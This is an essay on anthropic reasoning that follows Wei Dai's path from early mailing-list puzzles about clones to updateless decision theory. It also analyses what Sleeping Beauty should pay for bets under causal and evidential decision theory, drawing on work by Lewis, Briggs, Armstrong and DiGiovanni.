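Dai (1997), replying under the same title, defended the second set. Suppose the experimenter says nothing beforehand, and tells the volunteer on waking that he is not a clone but that a coin toss decided whether to make one. Dai thought the volunteer should give heads a credence of 1/2, just as he would if heads had only led someone to boil a glass of water. In the original puzzle, a volunteer who learns that he is not a clone knows the same things, so his credence should also be 1/2. Before the news, then, his credence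 in heads must have been 2/3. Elga (2000) argues in the same way, starting from a credence of 1/2 after the news and working backwards.

Yudkowsky objected that "you are not a clone" is relevant when the coin could have cloned you and irrelevant when it could only have boiled water. In a further message, Dai (1997) admitted that his justifications were "not terribly convincing", but asked what Yudkowsky would say about cases in between, such as a clone that was 1 per cent defective, or 10 per cent, or one that someone killed as soon as it woke. Dai could see no consistent answer except 1/2 in every case, and he also gave a betting argument.

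Bostrom joined the thread because he saw a connection with his work on the doomsday argument, an attempt to predict how long humanity will last from one's place in the order of human births. Two rules from that literature correspond to the two sets of answers. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) is to reason as if you were randomly selected from the observers in your reference class, the group among whom you might have found yourself. It leaves heads at 1/2 in Dai's puzzle. The self-indication assumption (SIA) is to treat your own existence as evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Adding it to the SSA raises heads to 2/3. Dai (1997) wrote to Bostrom that something like the SIA holds here if the second set of answers is correct. He also liked that the copying problem has a clear reference class, your potential clones. In most other problems, nobody knows how to draw the boundary of the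 class.

### Deciding for every copy

In January 1998, Dai, in *ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list*, invited people to discuss the idea that all possible universes exist. If they do, there may be a great many instances of any given person, which makes it hard to avoid asking which one you are. Dai (2001), in *no need for anthropic reasoning*, suggested avoiding such questions. The proposal begins with an oracle, a non-conscious machine built to pursue a goal, such as social welfare, by answering questions. Most proposals for the reference class exclude the oracle because it isn't conscious, so it can't reason as a random member of that class. Instead, it simulates all possible worlds and finds every significant instance of itself that is considering the same question. It estimates what would follow across all the worlds if every instance gave a particular answer, repeats this for each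 possible answer, and gives the one with the best results for its goal.

Dai thought conscious beings could do the same. When someone offers you a bet on a coin that has already landed, you know that it landed heads in some worlds and tails in others, and that these worlds contain instances of you that you can't tell apart. You consider what would happen if all of them accepted the bet and if all of them refused, so you don't need to ask how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

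Jacques Mallah, a physicist on the list, objected that you still need to know whether thoughts of the type "I saw heads" have more "measure", or weight, than "I saw tails" thoughts. Dai replied that anthropic reasoning "can't exist apart from a decision theory", because nothing constrains your beliefs if they don't affect what you do. Mallah was right that the method needs weights of some kind, since an agent who cares about many worlds has to decide how much each one counts. But the agent doesn't also have to divide each world's weight among the people it might be in that world. Lewis's version of decision theory includes that step, because it assigns a probability to every centred world.

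Dai changed his mind about this more than once. In June 2002, Dai, in *self-sampling assumption is incorrect*, tried to refute the SSA with an experiment on four copies of one person, A1, A2, B1 and B2. The experimenter shows both A copies the millionth binary digit of pi and both B copies the opposite digit. No copy knows which one it is, and each must guess the true digit. A copy that guesses correctly has a very pleasant experience, *E*₁, except that A2 has a slightly less pleasant one, *E*₂. If all the copies guess the digit they see, A1 and A2 are right. If they all guess the opposite, B1 and B2 are right. Someone who reasons as a random copy compares

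$$\tfrac14U(E_1)+\tfrac14U(E_2)\quad\text{with}\quad\tfrac12U(E_1)$$

and must choose the opposite digit, which leads to the same experience twice. But a person might reasonably prefer two different experiences to a repeat, even if one of them is a little worse. Dai therefore proposed that each copy should consider itself to be all four "simultaneously" and compare the two whole outcomes. On this view the SSA is only an approximation, which works when the value of a combination is the sum of the values of its parts.

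Dai withdrew the claim within two weeks. In July he explained in *SSA and game theory* (Dai 2002) that he had forgotten that each copy is a separate player. Suppose two copies of a person choose without knowing which copy they are, and their choices together determine his prizes. If both choose option 1, he gets a television and a stereo, his favourite combination. Neither copy can then do better by switching while the other keeps to option 1, so this pair of choices is an equilibrium. The copies can agree on it in advance, even if each reasons as if it were one of the two picked at random.

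Dai also gave an example in which he thought it was a mistake to consider yourself to be both players. In the "Amnesiac Prisoner's Dilemma", each player serves one year if both cooperate and five years if both defect. If only one defects, he serves three months and the other serves ten years. Neither remembers which player he is. Someone who considers himself to be both will cooperate, which Dai found counterintuitive. If you expect the other player to cooperate, you do better by defecting, whichever player you are. This analysis holds the other player's move fixed while you vary your own. Lewis's table of eight cases likewise allows one amnesiac to change direction without the other.

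By 2007 Dai had turned against self-sampling again, this time for good. In a message that he reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, a mad scientist has uploaded your brain and trapped you in a computer. He throws a ten-sided die and will support your family if you guess correctly whether it landed on 0. If it did, he makes 90 more copies of you before you answer. The copies are identical, so they all give the same answer. Counting one universe for each side of the die, 91 of the 100 copies are in the universe where the die landed on 0, so a randomly chosen copy should be 91 per cent confident of 0. Dai would still say that it didn't land on 0, because his family then gets support in nine universes rather than one. A reader of the repost pointed out that the credence of 0.91 might still be correct, since the scientist rewards a correct guess once per universe, however many copies make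 it. That seems right, but the example still shows that a person can choose well without using this credence, and that treating it as the chance of a good result is misleading.

In June 2009, Dai asked whether expected utility theory applies at all to self-locating uncertainty, which he called indexical uncertainty. Under the theory's independence axiom, you prefer *A* to *B* if and only if you prefer a gamble that gives *A* with probability *p* and otherwise *C* to one that gives *B* with probability *p* and otherwise *C*. This is reasonable when the alternatives are different possible worlds, because only one of them is actual, and what would have happened in another shouldn't affect what you want in this one. But two places in one world are both actual, so what happens in one can affect what you want in the other.

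Dai's example is again about a person and a clone, who wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the clone. The aim is for at least one of them to receive a vaccine that works, so both should press C. This answer is hard to reach by giving each location a utility and averaging. "I get vaccine A" has no fixed value, because it is worth less if the other person gets vaccine A too. "We both get vaccine A" has a value, but that value is the same whether you are the original or the clone, so your probability of being the original no longer matters.

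### The algorithm of 2009

Two months later, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) published the theory later called updateless decision theory, or UDT. He posted it on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and artificial intelligence, and described it as a synthesis of ideas discussed there and a few of his own. He asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has its own source code *S* and an input *X*, a string that contains all its memories and sensory data. It must return a decision, *Y*, as output.

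Dai treats the physical universe as a program that runs *S* at one or more places. If *S* returns *Y* on input *X*, every part of the program that calls *S* with *X* receives *Y*. The choice also affects any other program that is logically equivalent to *S*. *S* can't work out all these effects with certainty, so Dai gives it a "mathematical intuition", a component that estimates how likely they are. He leaves open how this component would work.

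The agent doesn't know which program is the real universe, so it starts with a list *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on of all the programs it cares about. Its utility function *U* assigns a value to each combination of execution histories, meaning complete accounts of how the programs run. In the notation of McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, the value of returning *Y* on input *X* is

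$$EU_X(Y)=\sum_{E}M(X,Y,E)\,U(E)$$

*E* is a combination of histories, and *M* is the probability, according to the mathematical intuition, that the programs would have those histories if the algorithm returned *Y* on input *X*. The algorithm returns the *Y* with the highest total. It uses *X* to identify which of its possible calls it is answering. It does not condition on *X*, which would mean ruling out some programs and giving the others more weight. If a program never calls *S* with *X* and doesn't depend on the answer in any other way, it adds the same amount to the value of every output, so the algorithm can ignore that program.

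In counterfactual mugging, not conditioning on what the agent learns changes the decision. Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. The agent starts with $100 and learns that the coin landed heads. If it conditions on this, it compares having nothing with having $100, and refuses. Dai's algorithm still counts the program in which the coin landed tails. If the prediction is certain to be correct, paying leads to an average balance of $5,050 and refusing leads to $100, so the algorithm pays.

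In ordinary cases the algorithm acts as a Bayesian would. Dai imagines an urn with five red balls and five white ones. As someone draws them one by one, the agent states a probability that the next ball is red, and a scoring rule rewards accuracy. The best policy over all the possible orders is to state the proportion of red balls among those left, which is also the probability that conditioning gives. The algorithm needs no separate rule for revising beliefs, so it avoids the problem that Lewis's insomniac raised.

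Sleeping Beauty also fits this framework. The program for heads calls her algorithm once and the program for tails calls it twice, each time with the same input, and she chooses one output for all three calls. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) grants that there is a fact about whether it is Monday or Tuesday. But according to its summary of Dai's idea, she can "act as if there were no fact of the matter" until she learns which day it is.

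### Lingens with one algorithm

Neither Lewis's paper nor Dai's posts apply this method to the two libraries, but it is easy to do. Suppose the two amnesiacs run the same algorithm and have the same input, down to the titles on the shelves, which Lewis's story allows but doesn't require. Both men then go the same way, which rules out the middle rows of the table, where both escape or both stay lost. Going down leaves cases 1 and 3, and going up leaves cases 6 and 8. Either way, exactly one man gets out, the one at Stanford if they go down and the one at Widener if they go up.

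If the algorithm's utility function gives the two men's escapes equal value, the two directions tie. They also tie on Lewis's method if Lingens thinks each library equally likely, so the two approaches can agree on what he should do here. They differ in what Lingens can want. On Lewis's theory he wants to be the man who gets out, so he prefers case 1 to case 3. Dai's utility function gives both cases the same value because they belong to the same history of the same world. A programmer could make it favour the man at Stanford, but then the man at Widener would also act for the Stanford man's benefit. Lewis introduced the example to show that an account of Lingens's deliberation must distinguish cases 1 and 3. The updateless calculation doesn't, which is a serious omission for anyone who thinks that self-interest of Lewis's kind is rational.

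If each man had a coin, he could go down on heads and up on tails. Both would then escape with probability 1/4, neither would with probability 1/4, and the expected number of escapes would still be one. Here the agent is choosing a rule that maps inputs to outputs, which the original algorithm did not handle well. Dai found the fault in a problem where Omega copies you, gives the copies the numbers 1 and 2, and pays each $10 if one chooses option A and the other chooses B. A copy that sees the number 1 and considers only what to do on that input cannot tell which option the other will take. Dai therefore revised the theory in 2010 as UDT1.1, in which the agent first chooses the best complete mapping from inputs to outputs, such as the winning "A on 1, B on 2", and then returns the output that mapping gives for its actual input.

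### Whether Lewis influenced Dai

*List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (Dai 2012) includes Sleeping Beauty and "indexical uncertainty in general", but the dates make it unlikely that Dai was responding to Lewis. In the comments, Dai explains that the first link in the list leads to a post he wrote in 1997, when he had no interest in AI and was wondering how people would deal with probabilities once minds could be copied. That post is evidently the copying puzzle, which came three years before Elga's paper. The message about the oracle came five months before Lewis's reply to Elga. Dai doesn't mention Lewis in any of these messages and posts, and without a citation there is no good reason to claim that Lewis influenced him directly.

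Dai may have met some of Lewis's ideas indirectly. In July 2002, more than a year after the oracle message, Finney wrote in *Re: being inside a universe* that he was reading James Joyce's book *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* on Dai's recommendation. Lewis was one of the founders of causal decision theory (CDT), which says an agent should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. The idea that all possible universes exist also resembles Lewis's modal realism, the view that other worlds are real, and the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists a 2010 message that connects modal realists with people interested in advanced AI. But Dai could have known of modal realism without having read Lewis on self-locating belief.

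Other influences are easier to document. Dai discussed the reference class with Bostrom, and his 2009 post mentions Yudkowsky's Timeless Decision Theory, which Yudkowsky had not yet published. In *decision theory papers* (April 2002), Dai recommended an article by the economist Barton Lipman about agents who don't know all the logical consequences of what they know. Lewis had set that kind of ignorance aside in 1979, but UDT requires it. Whether *S* returns *Y* on input *X* is a mathematical fact, so the proposition that it does is, in Lewis's sense, either the set of all possible worlds or the empty set. An agent that knew every such fact would already know its own output, so it would have nothing left to decide.

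## What Sleeping Beauty should pay for a bet, and whose gains count

In 1997 Dai supported his answer to the copying puzzle with an argument about how the volunteer should bet, and philosophers have often tried to settle Sleeping Beauty's credence in the same way. But the price she should pay for a bet depends on her decision theory and how much she cares about what happens at her other waking, as well as on her credence.

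### One ticket, four prices

Suppose that whenever Beauty wakes, the researchers offer her a ticket for *x* dollars that pays $1 if the coin lands tails. All her gains and losses go into one bank account, and she wants as much money in it as possible. On Sunday she can work out whether she would like her later self to buy. If the coin lands heads, she buys one ticket and loses *x*. If it lands tails, she buys two and gains 2(1 − *x*). The expected value of buying is therefore

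$$\tfrac12(-x)+\tfrac12\cdot 2(1-x)=1-\tfrac32x$$

This is positive for any price below 2/3 of a dollar, or about 67 cents. UDT gives the same answer, because Beauty chooses one output of her algorithm for all her wakings and counts the results of each waking. I will call 2/3 the policy price.

When she wakes, Beauty may reason differently. Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells her to choose the act that would be the best news to learn she had done. CDT counts only what the act would cause. Lewis defended a version of CDT in 1981. He used "dependency hypotheses", which are full accounts of how the things an agent cares about do and don't depend causally on what she does. If *K* stands for such a hypothesis and *V* for the value of doing *A* when *K* is true, then

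$$V_{EDT}(A)=\sum_K P(K\mid A)\,V(A,K)\qquad V_{CDT}(A)=\sum_K P(K)\,V(A,K)$$

The two formulas differ only when an act is evidence about something it doesn't cause. If the coin landed tails, Beauty's buying a ticket today doesn't cause her to buy one on the other day, but it is strong evidence that she does, because she is in exactly the same state of mind on both days. CDT therefore counts one ticket for today's purchase, and EDT counts two.

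| Beauty on waking | Expected value of buying | Top price |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer, CDT | ½(−*x*) + ½(1 − *x*) | 1/2 |
| Thirder, CDT | ⅓(−*x*) + ⅔(1 − *x*) | 2/3 |
| Halfer, EDT | ½(−*x*) + ½ · 2(1 − *x*) | 2/3 |
| Thirder, EDT | ⅓(−*x*) + ⅔ · 2(1 − *x*) | 4/5 |

Lewis was a halfer and a causal decision theorist, so he would refuse a ticket at 60 cents. On Sunday he would have wanted to buy it at every waking, because that gains an average of 10 cents per experiment. A thirder who follows EDT makes the opposite mistake, buying at 75 cents and losing an average of 12.5 cents per experiment. A halfer who follows EDT and a thirder who follows CDT would both pay up to the policy price, so they would bet identically. Armstrong (2017) concludes in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* that Beauty's actions alone reveal neither her credence nor her decision theory.

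### Certain losses

Rachael Briggs argued in 2010 that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers. Part of the case is a pair of Dutch books, and both agree with the prices in the table. (The bookmaker adds a few cents to each bet to make it attractive, which the figures here leave out.)

Christopher Hitchcock devised the Dutch book against halfers who follow CDT. On Sunday, Beauty accepts a bet that wins $15 on tails and loses $15 on heads. At each waking she accepts another that wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails, which amounts to selling twenty of the tickets at 50 cents each. She loses $5 overall however the coin lands. On heads she loses $15 and wins $10, and on tails she wins $15 and loses $10 at each of her two wakings.

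Briggs's own Dutch book is against thirders who follow EDT. In the Sunday bet, Beauty now wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. In the bet at each waking, she loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails, which is equivalent to buying twenty-five tickets at 80 cents each. She again loses $5 overall however the coin lands.

These losses count against Beauty only if she knows how the bookmaker operates. If he approached her on Monday but never on Tuesday, she would learn from his offer that it was Monday, and she could change her mind about the bet. Hitchcock solves this by having the bookmaker sleep and wake on Beauty's schedule, so that he never knows more than she does.

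Lewis could have accepted the loss without changing his credence. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, a blog post from 2008, compares Beauty's position to a prisoner's dilemma between clones. Each clone has a box and gets a better expected payoff by opening it, whatever the other does. But if both open their boxes, each can expect to lose $10, and if neither does, each gets nothing. CDT recommends opening the box even though the clones will choose alike. A causal decision theorist already accepts bad results of this kind, so one more need not show anything wrong with being a halfer. This seems a fair reply to Hitchcock's argument, although a thirder who follows CDT doesn't need it.

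### After the Monday news

The reply is no help if the researchers offer the ticket only once, after telling Beauty that it is Monday. She now buys one ticket at most, however the coin lands, so the expected value of the policy of buying is

$$\tfrac12(-x)+\tfrac12(1-x)=\tfrac12-x$$

The policy price of a ticket on tails is 1/2, but a Lewisian halfer, whose credence in heads has risen to 2/3, will pay only 1/3. CDT and EDT agree here because there is no second purchase for the first to be evidence about. The halfer can lose money even when no clone is involved. Suppose he buys a ticket for 49 cents on Sunday, when his credence in tails is 1/2, and sells it for 34 cents after learning that it is Monday. He has lost 15 cents however the coin landed.

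UDT therefore doesn't vindicate Lewis's position. A Lewisian halfer who follows EDT pays the policy price on waking, but not after the news. Thirders who follow CDT and double halfers who follow EDT pay it both times. Briggs proves that neither of these two can be Dutch-booked, assuming that Beauty expects to bet the same way at wakings she can't tell apart and that her betting is no evidence about the coin.

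Ackermans argued that a dream can lower a Lewisian's credence in heads to 1/3. If it does, and she follows CDT, her top price for a ticket rises from 50 cents to 67. The policy price stays the same, because the dream doesn't change what any ticket costs or pays.

### Adding and averaging

The policy price on waking depends on how the tickets count, so a price of 2/3 does not by itself favour the thirder. Suppose the researchers offer a ticket at every waking and later cancel any that Beauty bought on Tuesday. Only one ticket per experiment then counts, and the policy price falls to 1/2, although neither the coin nor Beauty's evidence about it has changed. A thirder who follows CDT also pays 1/2 without changing her credence, since she is 1/3 confident that it is Tuesday and the ticket will be cancelled.

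Beauty's goals are central to Armstrong's anthropic decision theory (ADT), which applies the updateless approach to such problems. ADT assigns no probabilities to being one copy rather than another. Its agents use the ordinary probability of the coin toss and look for "self-confirming linkings" between their decisions. A linking is a restriction on what two agents can jointly do, and it is self-confirming if believing it leads both agents to make it true. For two identical Beauties, "We will both decide the same way" is self-confirming, but "We will decide in opposite ways" is not, because they would still do the same thing if they both believed it.

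He then offers his Beauties a coupon that pays £1 on tails. A Beauty devoted to some cause, such as making paperclips, will pay up to £2/3, because on tails she buys two coupons and both help the cause. So will one who wants the greatest total well-being. A Beauty who wants the highest average well-being among her wakings will pay only up to £1/2, because two equal gains have the same average as one.

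An average also depends on who is included. If she averages over her own wakings and *n* other people, Armstrong's figures give a top price of

$$\frac{2(1+n)}{4+3n}$$

With no other people this is 1/2, with one it is 4/7, and with very many it approaches 2/3. Armstrong thinks this problem is closely analogous to one with the self-sampling assumption, which gives different probabilities when the reference class is enlarged.

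Selfishness is harder to define than altruism. Armstrong imagines two agents, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, who are identical except for their names. If the coin lands heads, only one of them exists, with equal probability, and if it lands tails, both do. A "physically" selfish Sleeping Beauty cares about what happens to her and gives no value to a world where only Snow White exists. The coupon is worth −*x* to her in a quarter of cases, nothing in another quarter, and 1 − *x* in the remaining half, so she pays up to 2/3. If the coin lands heads, a "psychologically" selfish Sleeping Beauty cares about whichever agent exists, because that agent is psychologically identical to her. If it lands tails, she cares only about herself, so she pays up to 1/2 for the coupon.

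These results for selfish agents are less secure than the others. A Beauty who cares about all her wakings can commit herself on Sunday, but selfish copies have different aims and can't rely on such a commitment. Armstrong needs a further principle, that agents should decide alike in any two situations with the same linked decisions and the same payoffs for each of them. He concedes that a causal decision theorist could object, because appealing to linked decisions seems to require assuming something like EDT.

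The choice between adding and averaging also matters for beliefs. Schwarz's 2025 defence of Lewis averaged the accuracy of Beauty's beliefs across her two tails wakings. Briggs had earlier linked this choice to decision theory. A causal decision theorist should add the accuracy at each waking, because neither has a causal effect on the other, and this leads to a credence of 1/3 in heads. An evidential decision theorist should average, because accuracy at one waking is conclusive evidence of equal accuracy at the other. If Briggs is right, Lewis's causal decision theory counts against his answer of 1/2. Schwarz supports averaging on other grounds, so he can reject the connection.

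### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom invented the presumptuous philosopher thought experiment as an objection to the self-indication assumption. In it, physicists have two theories that the evidence supports equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to do a simple experiment to decide between them. The philosopher tells them not to bother, because his own existence makes the theory with more observers about a trillion times as likely as the other.

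Dai turns this into a decision about whether to run an experiment that costs a dollar. If people skip it and assume the larger universe is real, but the smaller one is, a power plant built on the wrong theory will explode and kill someone. An updateless agent keeps its credence in each theory at 1/2. But its algorithm runs about a trillion times as often in the larger universe, so skipping the experiment saves a dollar for each of a trillion people there and causes one death in the smaller universe. Whether to skip it depends on how to add up small benefits to many people. Dai compares this to Yudkowsky's question of whether it is better to torture one person or to let an enormous number of people each get a speck of dust in the eye.

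Dai says more generally that "Updateless Decision Theory converts anthropic reasoning problems into ethical problems". He wasn't sure how to solve the ethical problems. At one time he wanted to discount the value of individuals by a measure based on complexity, and at another he thought the choice of prior might be more or less arbitrary.

Armstrong thinks the philosopher's bets make sense once his goals are clear. A philosopher who wants the greatest total well-being should accept enormous odds in favour of the larger universe, because so many copies of him will win there. A selfish one should bet at even odds, since he doesn't value the copies' winnings. (If each universe contained only one such philosopher, the number of other observers would make no difference.) But the conclusion about the selfish philosopher depends on the psychological version of selfishness. By Armstrong's reasoning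 about Snow White, a physically selfish philosopher would accept the enormous odds too, which is harder to explain by his concern for others.

### Keeping the credence and the decision theory

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni 2024) defends the combination on which Beauty pays 80 cents. DiGiovanni thinks Briggs's Dutch book doesn't show anything wrong with it. If Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, before she has any self-locating evidence, she sees that the two bets together lose money and commits to taking only the first. If she can't commit, then when she wakes she should do what looks best given what she now believes. He sees no reason for her to keep giving weight to the toss result that didn't occur.

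He also objects to choosing a theory of evidence because of the bets it leads to. If we did, someone unsure whether CDT or EDT is right would have to adjust her credence in heads to match her confidence in each, and she might have to adjust it again if she became more selfish. This is a good objection to inferring Beauty's credence from the policy price, and the cancelled Tuesday tickets support it. It is a weaker defense of paying 80 cents. Beauty can know when she wakes that agents who reason as she does lose money on average, and DiGiovanni has to say that this average, taken over both results of the toss, no longer matters to her.

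Halfers who follow EDT aren't always safe either. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2017) describes a variant of the puzzle in which evidential decision theorists lose whether they are halfers or thirders. This can happen, DiGiovanni explains, because Beauty's decisions can match even when her wakings differ in some irrelevant detail. In Meacham's case of the black and white rooms, a double halfer who sees a black room lowers her credence in heads to 1/3. If she also thinks that she would make the same choice in a white room, then under EDT she counts two tickets if the coin landed tails, and she will pay 80 cents for each.

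DiGiovanni gives his own case in which people share the same evidence but may decide differently. God tosses a coin and gives red jackets to ten people if it lands tails, or to one of them at random if it lands heads. Everyone in a red jacket may take a bet that wins $2 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Before the toss, each person's expected loss from planning to accept is 40 cents. But someone in a red jacket who keeps her credence in heads at 1/2 and cares only about her own winnings will accept.

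In the comments on the post, Dai also argued that agents who can modify themselves will often have reason to become updateless, so most future agents may descend from ones that did. He thought it would be odd if updating on self-locating evidence were correct and almost nobody did it. DiGiovanni replied that those agents' predecessors had committed them to being updateless, whereas he has no such predecessors. Dai then asked why a person who becomes updateless should start from his present beliefs. Such a person might decide that he would have resolved to be updateless at fifteen if he had known about the idea, and act as though he had.

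### What to expect, and what to want

Some critics on LessWrong think that UDT avoids the original question. One complained that it mostly evades anthropic reasoning. A person who goes through many copying experiments will observe heads and tails with some frequency, and it seems there should be a fact about which frequency to expect. Dai answered that he could say which copies would remember which frequencies, and asked what else there was to find out. In Sleeping Beauty, at least, he seems to be right that the frequencies don't settle the matter. If the researchers repeat the experiment many times, the coin lands heads in about half of the experiments, but only about a third of the wakings follow heads. Someone who wants to know what to expect still has to decide whether to count experiments or wakings.

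Dai has been more troubled by indexical values, preferences about what happens to oneself, here and now. In 2023 he put them first in a list of open problems in decision theory. He wrote that they "are not reflectively consistent", meaning that an agent who has them will have reason to get rid of them. The following example adapts Armstrong's remark that Beauty might not give up a chocolate on Monday to get three on Tuesday. Suppose she knows that the coin landed tails but not what day it is, and she cares only about the present waking. She would agree to the exchange, since she is as likely to gain three chocolates as to lose one. When she learns that it is Monday, she wants to back out. So before she learns the day, she has reason to change herself so that she won't back out.

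Dai admits that UDT avoids this problem only because its utility function cannot represent indexical values. The function can still favour one copy over another, as long as the weights are fixed in advance and don't change with what the agent observes. UDT is therefore consistent because it leaves out de se desires, which Lewis had argued are not equivalent to any desires about worlds.

In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai considers three ways to build a selfish agent. Its utility could depend on its own perceptions. It could have a fixed utility function over worlds, with a detailed description of the agent built into the function. Or it could start out caring about everyone and stop caring about anyone who hasn't observed what it has. The first and third agents refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, although beforehand they would have wanted to be agents who pay. The second is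 consistent, but people aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains.

Some readers of Dai's 2023 list thought that rational people should negotiate such conflicts away, as they might with a habit of valuing today's pleasures too highly over tomorrow's. Dai hasn't gone that far. He thinks people seem to have indexical values, and that falling back on CDT is unsatisfactory because anyone able to modify himself would have an incentive to abandon it. In his exchange with DiGiovanni, he could still imagine the question of whether people should have such values "being ultimately resolved either way".
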